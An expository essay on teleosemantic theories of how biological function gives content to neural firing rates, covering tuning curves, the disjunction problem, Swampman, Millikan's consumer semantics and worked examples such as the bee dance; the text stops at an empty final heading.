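# What neural firing rates represent: how biological function gives content to sensory and motor states

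## Firing rates and the question of what they represent

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories according to which what an internal state represents depends on biological function, meaning what the state, or the systems that produce and use it, are for. Philosophers developed these theories to explain beliefs, desires and perceptions, but they also apply to the states that neuroscientists measure, the most familiar being the firing rate of a neuron. A neuroscientist who finds that a cell fires faster when something moves to the right will often say that the cell represents rightward motion. That claim goes beyond the measurement, because a representation has content, meaning that it presents the world as being some way, and it can therefore be wrong.

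### Spikes, rates and tuning curves

Neurons signal to one another mostly with spikes, also called action potentials. A spike is a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one to two milliseconds (Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, *Neuronal Dynamics*). A neuron's spikes are much alike, so what varies is their number and timing. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second, which researchers usually average over a short window or over many presentations of the same stimulus. Some neuroscientists think the exact timing of spikes matters more than the rate, but the puzzles about content below would arise for timing too.

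To find out what drives a neuron, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus and records the mean rate at each value. The resulting function is the neuron's tuning curve. A standard example comes from the middle temporal area, or MT, a region of the primate visual cortex that specialises in motion. In the marmoset, according to *A simpler primate brain*, 80 to 90 per cent of MT neurons fire at clearly different rates for different directions of motion. Each has a direction for which its rate is highest, its "preferred direction", and the rate falls away on either side. *ARTFLOW*, a network model of how a moving animal could estimate its own motion, gives the fall-off a simple formula, here with a peak rate in front:

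rate = peak × exp(3 × (cos(difference from preferred direction) − 1))

Suppose the peak is 60 spikes per second and the preferred direction is rightward (0°). Dots drifting to the right then produce 60 spikes per second on average, dots drifting 30° away from that direction about 40, dots 60° away about 13, and dots at a right angle about 3. The rate drops to half its peak at roughly 40° from the preferred direction. Tuning in real marmoset neurons is a little narrower, at around 33° for moving stripes.

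### Populations and decoding

This one neuron's firing rate is a poor guide to direction. A rate of 40 fits motion 30° above rightward and motion 30° below it equally well. The spike count also varies from trial to trial. If spikes arrive at random around the mean rate (a Poisson process, the usual simplification), a neuron averaging 40 per second produces about 8 spikes in a fifth of a second, with a standard deviation of about 3. Counts of 5 and 11 are both ordinary, yet on the tuning curve they correspond to directions about 45° and 14° from rightward.

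A second neuron with a different preferred direction removes the first ambiguity. The table gives mean rates for the neuron above and for a neighbour whose curve has the same shape but is centred on 60°.

| Direction of motion | Neuron preferring 0° | Neuron preferring 60° |
|---|---|---|
| −30° | 40 | 3 |
| 0° | 60 | 13 |
| 30° | 40 | 40 |
| 60° | 13 | 60 |
| 90° | 3 | 40 |

Rates of 40 and 40 in the two neurons go with motion at 30°, and rates of 40 and 3 go with motion at −30°. In a population code, the joint activity of many such neurons specifies a value that no single rate does. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* describes the trade-off behind this arrangement. A neuron with a broad tuning curve covers many directions but separates neighbouring ones badly, and a neuron with a narrow curve does the reverse, so sensory systems use many neurons with overlapping curves.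 Early work on MT suggested that single neurons could account for how well animals judged direction. Later work showed that the activity of a pool of neurons must be combined, as *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* recounts.

Inferring the stimulus from the firing rates is called decoding. Using the table to get from 40 and 3 to −30° is an example of template matching, a decoding method that picks the direction whose expected rates are closest to the observed rates. Montijn, Vinck and Pennartz (2014) compare this method with two others in *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*. One adds up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by its rate, and the other computes the probability of each stimulus given the response.

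Successful decoding shows that the information is available to someone who has the table, but not that anything in the brain has or uses the table. What a decoder can extract also depends on how powerful it is. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that the output of the retina already contains the information needed to identify an object, but in a form too tangled for a simple decoder to extract. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects on his blog to how researchers describe cells in the primary visual cortex. Many of these cells fire more for edges at one angle than at others, and researchers commonly say that they code for orientation. This implies that the rest of the brain uses the rate to find out about orientation, but a tuning curve establishes only that the rate varies with orientation.

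### Why correlation does not settle content

One problem with the view that a state represents whatever it correlates with is that any firing rate correlates with many things. When a ball rolls to the right in front of a monkey, the MT neuron's rate goes up with the motion of the ball, the motion of the pattern of light that the ball reflects into the eye, and the wave of activity that crosses the retina. Baker and colleagues give a similar list for the edge-sensitive cells of the primary visual cortex. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a patch of visual texture, and on a purely correlational view it represents all three at once.

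Some of these overlaps are accidents of the experiment. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimenter who looks for a neural response to ripeness in apples, using a variety that is red when ripe and green when unripe. A response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can separate the two by using a variety that can be both ripe and green.

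Better controls do not solve the problem in the case of the ball, however. The ball affects the neuron through light and retinal activity, and when an experimenter separates these steps, the neuron's firing correlates better with the nearer ones. MT experiments routinely separate them, since the "moving" dots on a monitor are only pixels switching on and off, and the neurons still fire. More generally, information about a source cannot increase as a signal passes along a chain, so if the ball affects the firing rate only through the retina, the rate carries at least as much information about the retina as about the ball. A theory on which a state represents its best correlate would therefore tend to imply that the neuron represents its own inputs rather than the ball.

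The simplest causal theory says that a state represents whatever causes it. A second and more serious problem with this theory is that it cannot explain error. People sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. Baker and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that sockets produce exactly the same activity as faces in the fusiform face area, a region of visual cortex that responds strongly to faces. (In the experiment from which they take the case, the two responses differed somewhat.) Intuitively, the activity represents a face, and when a socket causes it, it misrepresents the socket as a face. But on the simple theory, the activity represents "a face or a socket", because sockets are among its causes, and that content is true of a socket. If the front of a car also causes the activity, the content becomes "a face or a socket or a car". The theory adds every cause to the content, so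 it can never count the activity as a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or".

Asking for the strongest correlate, and not just for any cause, does not rule out disjunctive contents such as "a face or a socket". Suppose that out of 1,000 glances, 100 fall on faces, 10 on sockets and 890 on other things, and that the activity occurs for every face, every socket and nothing else. A face is present on 91 per cent of the occasions when the activity occurs, while "a face or a socket" is present on all of them. Pohl and colleagues define two measures that make the comparison exact. Both start from the mutual information between a feature and a response, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about the feature gives sensitivity, and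 dividing it by the total variability of the response gives specificity; each runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the activity has a sensitivity to faces of about 0.90 and a specificity of about 0.84. For faces-or-sockets, both are exactly 1. The disjunction will always score at least as well as the intended content, because it is built from the cases in which the activity occurs.

Pohl and colleagues want to sort the kinds of evidence that neuroscientists offer, and do not claim that these measures define content. They add a further dimension for whether the brain uses the response, and they allow that a representation can be inaccurate. For example, somebody who is bad at telling trees apart may represent a tree as a beech and often be mistaken. They also stress that the measures depend on which features the experimenter includes, and this creates the difficulty. No experimenter would include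 "face or socket" as a candidate, surely because faces matter to people and faces-or-sockets do not. But that is a judgement about what the activity is good for, which the experimenter cannot get from the correlations.

Another possibility is that a state represents only what causes it in good conditions, such as bright light and close range. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called proposals of this form "type 1" theories. They need an account of what makes conditions good. If good conditions are defined as those in which only faces cause the activity, the account assumes the content it was meant to explain.

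Some errors also leave correlation intact. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses, which flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right. But the wearer's visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's, because each location still produces a distinct state. If the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are, the amount of information it carries cannot explain the error.

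### Two questions and a word with several uses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what gives a representation its particular content. The first question arises because a person's heart rate rises with excitement and a tree's rings correlate with its age, but few people would say that the rings can be mistaken about the tree's age. The second asks, for example, what makes a representation about faces rather than faces-or-sockets. Answering one question need not answer the other. An experiment might show that an animal relies on a state to guide its behaviour without showing what the state is about.

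Researchers disagree about what firing rates represent, partly because they use the word "representation" for different things. Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish three uses. In the loosest, a state represents anything it carries information about. This use is common in machine learning, where the activity of a layer in an artificial network counts as a representation of the input. A stricter use requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could exploit. Neuroscientists who decode stimuli with simple decoders usually have this use in mind. The strictest, which many philosophers favour, requires that the system actually use the state. At a 2024 conference, the group asked visitors to their poster which use they had in mind when thinking about representation and which when publishing.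 Some used a looser notion in publications than in their thinking, and nobody used a stricter one. The poll was informal, but it suggests that some researchers use the word in papers to claim more than their evidence can support.

In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) asked 266 researchers who had published studies on spatial cells in the hippocampus or on pattern analysis of brain scans what they meant by "representation". The 102 who answered the questions gave nearly as many definitions. Some described neural activity that points to a feature of the world, while others said the activity carries information, encodes the feature or maps it.

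Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers short descriptions of brain activity and asked which verbs fitted. A large majority held that cognition involves representations. But the neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that a particular response to faces "represents" faces, and they preferred "responds to" and "processes". Telling them that a wider network used the response made no detectable difference to their answers about "represents". When an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, they were unwilling to call that an error, though the philosophers were less unwilling. The three disciplines otherwise differed little in the analysis, which left out computer scientists.

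Favela and Machery conclude that scientists should reform the concept or drop it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary under the same title, replies that the study's design is ill-suited to supporting that conclusion, which he thinks rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, go further and hold that some imprecision is unavoidable until the science is more advanced. They may be right about the word "representation", but anyone who wants to say that a neural state can be mistaken still faces the socket problem, whatever they call the state.

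### The teleosemantic answer and its rivals

Teleosemantic theories take the missing standard of correctness from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, on the usual view because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function and is failing at it. Likewise, activity in the face area is about faces if selection favoured the mechanism that produces it for responding to faces, or if the systems that respond to it (its consumers) have succeeded in their own tasks because faces were present. When a socket triggers the activity, its function stays the same, so it is still about faces and is therefore inaccurate. This standard is descriptive, like the statement "this kidney is not working", and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. It also bears on what counts as a representation at all,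 since tree rings correlate with age but do not have the function of informing anything about it.

Rival theories explain content without relying on biological function. Pure information theories hold that a state's content is what it carries information about, which leaves them directly exposed to the disjunction problem. Fred Dretske, who gave the best-known version in 1981, later added functions to account for error. Structural theories hold that a set of states represents things by preserving the relations among them, as a map does. Vilarroya notes, however, that a long enough search will find some such correspondence between almost any two patterns. Deflationary views, such as Frances Egan's in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), treat talk of content as a way for scientists to describe and explain what a brain does, and deny that a theory must find some further property in the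 neurons that makes the description true.

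## Where a neural state gets its function

The function of a can opener depends on what its designer intended. Intentions already have content, so a theory that used such functions to explain content would be circular. Most teleosemantic theories therefore base functions on natural selection or a similar process that involves no intentions.

### Selected effects

According to the selected-effects theory, the usual view of biological function, a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for doing. The pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, releases the hormone melatonin when the light dims. Suppose that some animals in an ancestral population had glands that did this, while others had glands that released melatonin at any hour. The animals with well-timed glands left more offspring, who inherited them, until almost every gland in the population was well timed. Present-day glands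 would then exist partly because earlier ones released melatonin at dusk, and doing that would be their function. A gland that stopped releasing melatonin after an injury would still have this function, because it descends from glands that were selected for it, and so it would be failing to do what it is supposed to do.

Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), defends a precise version of this theory. On her definition, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that raised the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the part. (Inclusive fitness counts an animal's own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help.) Since the definition refers to what earlier parts did, a damaged part keeps its function even if its present structure prevents it from performing that function.

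An account that lists only present causal powers cannot separate the two. The best-known such account comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, for whom a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. Biologists often analyse organisms this way, and defenders of selected effects accept the practice. But Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that a part can have a function in Cummins's sense only if it is able to perform it. A diseased heart that cannot pump would therefore not have pumping as its function, so its failure to pump would not count as a malfunction. The account also gives functions to things that have no purpose. Clouds would have the function of producing rain because they contribute it to the water cycle, but a cloud that produces none is not defective.

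Some philosophers reply that a malfunctioning part is one that behaves untypically for its kind. Millikan objects that in some species most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, even though that is what they are for. She also argues that we cannot list a thing's present powers without choosing background conditions. A mouse runs from a cat, but not under water or without oxygen. The relevant conditions cannot be the average ones for mice, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average would change but the remaining mouse's purposes would not. The natural choice is the conditions in which such behaviour helped earlier mice survive, and identifying those requires facts about history.

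Theories that base function on past selection must also specify how far back to look. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flippers are not for flying. Several philosophers therefore count only recent selection, including the selection that maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations. Limiting the history to recent selection does not settle which of a trait's several useful effects is its function. Philosophers have long disputed this question in the case of frogs' prey-detecting neurons.

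### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Selection over generations may explain why primates have an area such as MT, but it cannot directly explain a firing pattern a person acquires for traffic lights, since no ancestor's fitness depended on traffic lights.

Dretske gave an early answer in 1986 that appealed to conditioning, in which reward changes behaviour. An animal's brain already contains states that indicate conditions around it. If a movement is rewarded in one of those conditions, conditioning can make the state that indicates it control the movement. The state then has the function of indicating that condition, and it fails to perform this function when something else activates it.

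Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, develop a related answer at the level of synapses, the connections between neurons. They imagine a rat in an enclosure where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. Suppose the red-driven neuron fires at 50 spikes per second when the rat faces something red and at 5 when it faces something blue, and the other neuron does the reverse. At first the rat bites everything. Because only biting red things brings food, the synapse from the red-driven neuron survives while the other disappears.

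When the rat entered the enclosure, firing at 50 spikes per second in the red-driven neuron did not have the function of triggering feeding. Nothing in the rat's ancestry favoured red things over blue, and if the experimenter had made the blue things edible, the other synapse would have survived. After the training, the firing has this function because it triggered feeding on earlier occasions, and that effect led the brain to keep the synapse. If a drug now blocks the synapse, so that the neuron fires but no feeding follows, the synapse is malfunctioning in the same sense as the injured gland. Garson and Papineau use the term "differential persistence" for this process, in which one structure outlasts its competitors because of an effect it has. It can apply to a group of synapses as well as to one. They also allow that if fast firing led the brain to keep a synapse, a train of spikes with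 that count is the vehicle of the content.

Garson and Papineau cite research on dopamine as evidence that brains work like this. Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in bursts when a reward is unexpected. Rats will repeatedly stimulate these neurons if they can, which suggests that the dopamine reinforces whatever the rat has just done. One hypothesis is that the burst reaches many synapses at once but strengthens only those that were active in producing the rewarded behaviour. The evidence that dopamine acts as a reinforcing signal is better than the evidence that synapses compete in this way, and Garson and Papineau acknowledge that the link from the bursts to reinforcement is less clearly understood.

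In 2008 the philosopher Justine Kingsbury questioned whether learning is a selection process. Genes copy themselves, while synapses only last or disappear, as rocks on a beach do. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau agree that synapses do not copy themselves, but deny that functions require copying. They argue that rocks differ from synapses because rocks do not compete: the rate at which one erodes has no effect on the others. This is doubtful, since stones on a beach grind against each other. Garson and Papineau also suggest that selection usually builds on its own results. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that wins the competition for a target cell can grow new branches and compete again, and nothing similar happens to rocks. But they hesitate to make this a requirement. Dark wings spread among the peppered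 moths of industrial Manchester, possibly in a single simple step, and many people would say that the wings have the function of camouflage. Requiring both competition and accumulation distinguishes synapses from rocks, but leaves cases like the moth unclear.

Some learning involves no reward. A dog hears a bell before each meal, and the neurons that respond to the bell become connected to those that respond to food only because they have fired together. No useful effect explains why the new connection lasts, so differential persistence gives it no function. Garson and Papineau explain such cases with Millikan's notion of a derived function. Some mechanisms have the general function of producing things that suit the circumstances, and each product gets a specific function from the mechanism. A chameleon's camouflage mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the background. If the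 animal sits on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors encountered, its skin colour has the function of hiding it against that yellow. Likewise, if conditioning evolved because it forms connections that match regularities in an animal's surroundings, the dog's connection has the function of matching the regularity between bells and food.

A derived function can belong to something that has never worked. If the chameleon is on a yellow background and its mechanism wrongly turns the skin green, the green skin still has the function of hiding the animal against yellow. The rat's synapse, by contrast, had to work before it could have a function based on past success.

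The weakness of derived functions is that they may be very unspecific. Shea (2018) illustrates this with two cases in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Human infants prefer to look at faces and learn to tell people apart by them. If the mechanism evolved to track individuals, the state an infant acquires for a particular person has the function of tracking that person. Classical conditioning, the kind of learning the dog undergoes, has a far more general purpose, something like tracking whatever useful thing goes with a given input. A new conditioned association therefore has a highly indeterminate function until it begins to control behaviour and feedback from that behaviour makes the function more definite.

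The rat's synapse might have functions of both kinds, since reward learning itself evolved. The two functions differ when a reward brings no biological benefit, as when rats learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of their brains. If reinforcement creates functions directly, the lever-pressing has the function of delivering the stimulation. If its function has to come from the evolved purpose of reward learning, which was presumably to secure things like food, each press fails to serve that purpose.

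### Shea's task functions

Shea first identifies what a whole organism or machine achieves, then asks how its internal states contribute. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly and one of several processes has stabilised it. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to different inputs and under different relevant conditions. For example, when someone reaches for an object and an experimenter moves it during an eye movement, so that the person does not notice, the hand still adjusts its course and reaches the object. A ball that shakes itself until it reaches the bottom of a crater does not get there robustly, because its shaking is not a response to anything.

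A robust outcome may not be a success, so Shea also requires stabilisation, which can come from natural selection, learning from feedback, or contribution to an organism's survival. For example, people who put on goggles that shift the visual scene 15 degrees to the left at first reach too far to the right, and over a series of trials feedback from their errors corrects their reaching. *E. coli* bacteria turn in a random direction when they detect more of a harmful chemical, and this has often kept the individual bacterium alive. Shea's list is narrower than the formula the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973, which counts any effect that explains why a thing is still there. On that formula, a leaking hose would have the function of emitting gas if the gas poisoned everyone who came to repair it.

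Survival is the least specific of the three, because staying alive preserves all of an organism's behaviour, useful or not, whereas reward strengthens a particular behaviour. Survival alone also can't explain every function. Some male spiders mate with females that then eat them, and Shea explains the function of this behaviour by natural selection, which favoured it because it produced offspring. He also allows functions that come from deliberate design, but sets them aside because they depend on what the designer had in mind.

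A simplified version of Shea's own toy machine shows how task functions bear on internal states. The machine runs along a track with a charger at the 10-metre mark. An internal register r tracks its position, another holds a target value t, and the difference between them drives the wheels:

d = t − r

At first t changes at random, and the machine stops in different places. When it happens to stop at the charger, with t at 10, the recharging fixes t at that value. From then on, starting at 4 metres gives d = 6 and the machine rolls forward, and starting at 13 gives d = −3 and it rolls back. Reaching the charger is now robust and stabilised by learning. If a fault makes r read 3 metres too high, the machine stops at 7 metres, and r's misrepresentation of its position explains this failure. If the same machine, with the same faulty register, had come together by accident a moment ago, stopping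 at 7 metres would not be a failure.

### Accounts with little or no history

Selection in the distant past is hard to observe, which makes it hard to find out what a state's function is. Bence Nanay's *Teleosemantics without Etiology* proposes a theory of function that doesn't rely on past selection ("etiology" here means causal history). In this theory functions are modal, meaning that they depend on what would happen. Roughly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would contribute to fitness, so the theory can allow for malfunction without appealing to ancestors. Nanay applies the theory only to the states most directly involved in guiding action.

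The theory gives different results for the rat. As soon as the rat enters the enclosure, before any reward, firing in the red-driven neuron has the function of starting feeding. If the experimenter poisons the red things overnight, the firing loses this function at once on the rough formulation, because feeding would no longer help. On Garson and Papineau's view, the firing keeps this function, but the environment has changed so that performing it no longer helps the rat.

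Shea objects that forward-looking accounts in general yield too many functions. Almost any behaviour would be useful in some circumstances, if only through a series of lucky accidents. The theory has to limit the circumstances, and if it limits them to those the organism's ancestors evolved to deal with, it depends on history again. He also objects that a future benefit cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now. Nanay could answer that functions only have to supply a standard of success and need not explain why anything exists. That would answer the second objection but not the first.

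Gualtiero Piccinini's goal-contribution theory defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A stopped heart fails to make the contribution that hearts regularly make. The theory uses some history, since the population that determines what is regular may extend into the past. Millikan's mating displays are awkward for the theory because an effect that seldom occurs has to count as a regular contribution. Newly learned states are awkward too, because the rat's firing pattern may be the only one of its type, and then only its own earlier contributions could establish a regularity.

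### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a freak accident in a swamp produced an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the selected-effects theory his heart does not have the function of pumping blood. On standard teleosemantic theories his brain states have no content, which means he has no beliefs. Many people find this unbelievable. The conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave this as their most important reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

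Millikan accepts the consequence. She offers her definition as a theory of what functions are, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O, and does not claim that it matches how people use the word. Turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign of an acid, but it is not what makes something an acid. In the same way, intricate organisation for survival is a reliable sign of functions, because nothing in the actual world is organised like that without the right history. An accidental duplicate would show the sign without having the functions. Neander adds that people think otherwise because they are used to inferring functions from the appearance of design, a habit that misleads them in an imaginary case where nothing did the designing. Both compare a Swampman with thoughts to water without H₂O, which people in 1700 could easily have imagined although it was never possible.

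The comparison with water works only if we have an independent reason to think that content depends on history. Millikan has argued that generalisations about humans do not extend to Swampman, because *Homo sapiens* is a historical kind and he does not belong to it. Shea replies that some generalisations do extend to him, since he would fall off a cliff in the same way as any human, and that Millikan has not shown that generalisations about content are different.

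A better reason is that without a history, nothing determines which of Swampman's states are errors. Davidson might mistake an elm for a beech. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, his state is wrong because it is about beeches, and it is about beeches because they shaped it when he learned to recognise them. If Swampman's copy of the state fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing makes it about beeches, and applying it to an elm is no mistake. This argument is strong as long as no forward-looking account can explain what makes a state an error. But consciousness raises a problem for Millikan and Neander's position. If Swampman has a sensation of red when he first appears, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. To avoid this conclusion, Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, while Neander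 denied that a conscious being must have states with content. Many philosophers would reject both claims.

David Papineau's reply concedes more. He says Swampman might well have thoughts, but teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no swamp creatures. This avoids the incredible verdict that Swampman has no thoughts, but it probably concedes too much. Peter Schulte objects that the concession is incompatible with reducing content to function, because if some possible being could have thoughts without any history of selection, it is hard to see how having thoughts could consist in having such a history. Papineau also grants that explanations in terms of present properties would cover both actual creatures and Swampman. Shea thinks Papineau should not grant that these explanations are as good as historical ones, because that would leave no reason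 to prefer the historical ones.

Shea's own theory makes the consequence easier to accept. He imagines two swamp macaques, one disposed to grasp the grapes it sees and the other to grasp 15 degrees to the right of them. He argues that neither is getting anything right or wrong at the moment it appears. (Nanay could disagree, since grasping grapes would already be good for a macaque.) After a short time, the first macaque's reaching has fed it and the reward has reinforced the reaching, so the behaviour has a task function and the states that guide it can be accurate or inaccurate. If all functions were evolutionary, the macaque would never have such states, however long it lived. Shea still has to say that the states have no content at first, but he restricts this claim to fairly simple processes such as the control of reaching, and leaves open whether a swamp human would have conscious thoughts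 from the start. Most people are much more confident that Swampman must be thinking than that a firing rate in a newly formed motor system must already be about something.

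## How the use of a sensory state fixes what it represents

A heart has a function, but neither the heart nor the blood it pumps represents anything, so Millikan's version of teleosemantics requires more than a function. On her view, a producer generates a representation, a consumer responds to it, and either natural selection or learning has adapted the producer and consumer to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. The first beaver is the producer of the splash, and the others are its consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a motor system that turns the body.

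In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) treats interpretation as action. A consumer interprets a state by behaving in a way that suits some condition in the world, and that condition is the state's content. The consumer doesn't have to understand anything. This avoids a regress, because if interpreting a state meant having a further thought about it, the content of that thought would need explaining too, and so on without end.

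### Mapping rules and the bee dance

On Millikan's theory, we find the content of a state by first identifying its consumer and the consumer's function. We then look at the past occasions on which performing this function helped consumers of that kind persist. On those occasions, the producer's states corresponded systematically to the world, and this correspondence helps explain the consumer's success. Millikan calls the correspondence a mapping rule. The content of a state is whatever the rule pairs it with.

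She calls the conditions on those occasions Normal conditions, and they need not be common. For a sperm cell, they include the presence of an egg, although nearly all sperm die without meeting one.

Her favourite example is the dance of the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and runs in a straight line while waggling its body. The angle between this run and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the length of the run varies with the distance. The consumers are the bees that watch and then fly out, and the relevant function of their flights is to reach food. In the past, flights that followed a dance at 40 degrees to the vertical found food when there was nectar at 40 degrees from the sun, and the same held for other angles. A dance at 40 degrees therefore means that there is nectar in that direction, and it is false if there is none. (It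 also has the directive content that the bees should go there.)

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, uses a simplified dance to show how the consumers determine the rule. Suppose that a dance has between one and five waggles and that nectar lies at one of five distances. There are 120 ways to pair the dances with the distances one to one, and the table gives two of them. (In real dances a longer run goes with a greater distance.)

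| Waggles | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

If the watching bees have always flown 100 metres after a dance of three waggles, their flights have succeeded when the nectar was 100 metres away, so three waggles mean nectar at 100 metres. If they had always flown 60 metres instead, three waggles would mean nectar at 60 metres, provided that dancers used three waggles for nectar at that distance often enough to make the flights worthwhile. Millikan sometimes writes as if the correspondence between dances and places came first and functions served only to explain error. Shea argues that this gets the order wrong, because correspondences are far too easy to find and only the explanation of the bees' success determines which one gives the dance its content.

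The first rule has a formula (300 metres divided by the number of waggles), while the second is just a list, which gives no content to a dance that isn't on it. Suppose that by chance no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees to the vertical. If bees convert angles into directions by a single mechanism, selection has favoured that mechanism for matching direction to angle in general, and a dance at 84 degrees gets its content from the general rule. The dance then has a derived function, like a chameleon's skin when the animal is on an unfamiliar shade of yellow.

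### A firing rate that guides a turn

The same steps work for a firing rate. In this invented example, a cell in an animal's visual system fires at 10, 30 or 50 spikes per second, and the animal turns by −20, 0 or +20 degrees, with positive angles to the right. The consumer is the motor system that makes the turn, and its function is to point the animal at its prey. Turns of −20 degrees succeeded when the prey was at −20 degrees, and likewise for the other two. The successes fit a simple rule, where r is the firing rate:

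direction of target = r − 30 degrees

A rate of 50 therefore means that there is a target 20 degrees to the right.

Now suppose a prism in front of the animal's eye makes the cell fire at 40 spikes per second when the target is straight ahead. According to the rule, a rate of 40 means the target is 10 degrees to the right, so the animal turns 10 degrees to the right and misses. The state is inaccurate, and the rule also gives the size and direction of the error. As with the new dance, this assumes that a single mechanism converts rates into turns. If the motor system had three separate responses to three rates, a rate of 40 might have no content.

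Like the prism glasses in the earlier example, this prism need not reduce the information that the rate carries. Suppose it adds 10 spikes per second to the response to every target. On a theory that bases content on present correlations, a rate of 40 spikes per second would come to mean "straight ahead", and the state would be accurate. On Millikan's theory, the state is inaccurate because the rule depends on earlier successes, which the prism cannot change. The animal need not be damaged for this to happen. As Millikan notes, producers sometimes have to work under conditions that are not normal for them, and what they produce may then be unable to perform its function.

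If the animal keeps the prism, feedback may retrain the motor system to turn by r − 40 degrees, so that its turns succeed again. If learning can create functions, the mapping rule eventually changes too, and a rate of 40 comes to mean "straight ahead". The theory doesn't specify how many successes this takes, though the rate is clearly an error on the first trial and clearly no longer one after a thousand successful trials.

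The prism also helps with the earlier worry that an MT neuron's firing correlates better with activity in the retina than with a moving ball. The prism shifts the target's image to a different part of the retina, and the cell fires as it always has for an image there. The firing rate still matches the activity in the retina, but the turn fails because it can succeed only if the target itself is where the rule places it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that neither the light from an animal's prey nor the image on its retina can feed the animal.

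Several philosophers hold that a state's content includes only the conditions specific to that state. This excludes gravity and oxygen, which a critic might say the theory should include because a successful turn also depends on them. The animal needs oxygen whether the cell fires at 10 spikes per second or at 50, but it needs a target 20 degrees to the right only when the cell fires at 50.

### An alarm that is usually false

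A state need not usually accompany what it represents. Take another invented case, in which the firing of an alarm neuron makes an animal flee. The neuron fires 100 times, 5 times when there is a predator and 95 times when a cloud passes over. Each escape is worth 100 units of fitness and each false alarm costs 1 unit, so the net gain is:

(5 × 100) − (95 × 1) = 405

The alarm is beneficial as long as more than one firing in 101 coincides with a predator. The firing means that there is a predator, although this is false 95 per cent of the time. Fleeing helped five times, each time because a predator was there, and this explains why the animal still has the neuron. If the firing represented whatever usually accompanies it, it would represent clouds, but clouds do not explain why the animal still has the neuron.

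Papineau makes the same point about vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the call for eagles. He supposes that most of these calls are responses to clouds or aeroplanes, though he doesn't claim this is true of real monkeys. Looking up at a cloud is wasted effort, so the call gets its function from the occasions when there really was an eagle.

The neuron's firing could mean only that there might be a predator, which would make most of the 100 firings true. The frequency of predators helps explain why the neuron was beneficial overall, but it doesn't explain any particular escape, because running saves an animal only when a predator is actually there. Millikan's procedure is to start from the successes and identify what made them possible, which favours the stronger content, that there is a predator. Someone who thinks the theory should explain the overall benefit instead could reasonably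 prefer the weaker content.

The philosopher Tyler Burge uses the prey's response to predators to argue that biological functions cannot explain accuracy. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) quotes his argument that responding successfully to a predator is different from detecting it accurately, so a state can be inaccurate without any failure of function. Burge is right that the alarm system is not malfunctioning when a cloud sets it off, and it may be the best system that could have evolved. But a function can go unfulfilled without a malfunction. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, even when nothing is wrong with them. In the same way, the alarm's function goes unfulfilled on the 95 false alarms, because the animal does not escape from anything.

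An animal can also succeed when its representation is false. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, but happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but its belief has not performed its own function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to the presence of water in the stream. Mann and Pain (2021) point out in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that states can also be true by accident. If the cell that guides turning misfires at 50 spikes per second just when a target is 20 degrees to the right, its state is true and the turn succeeds, but only by luck.

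### Papineau's success conditions

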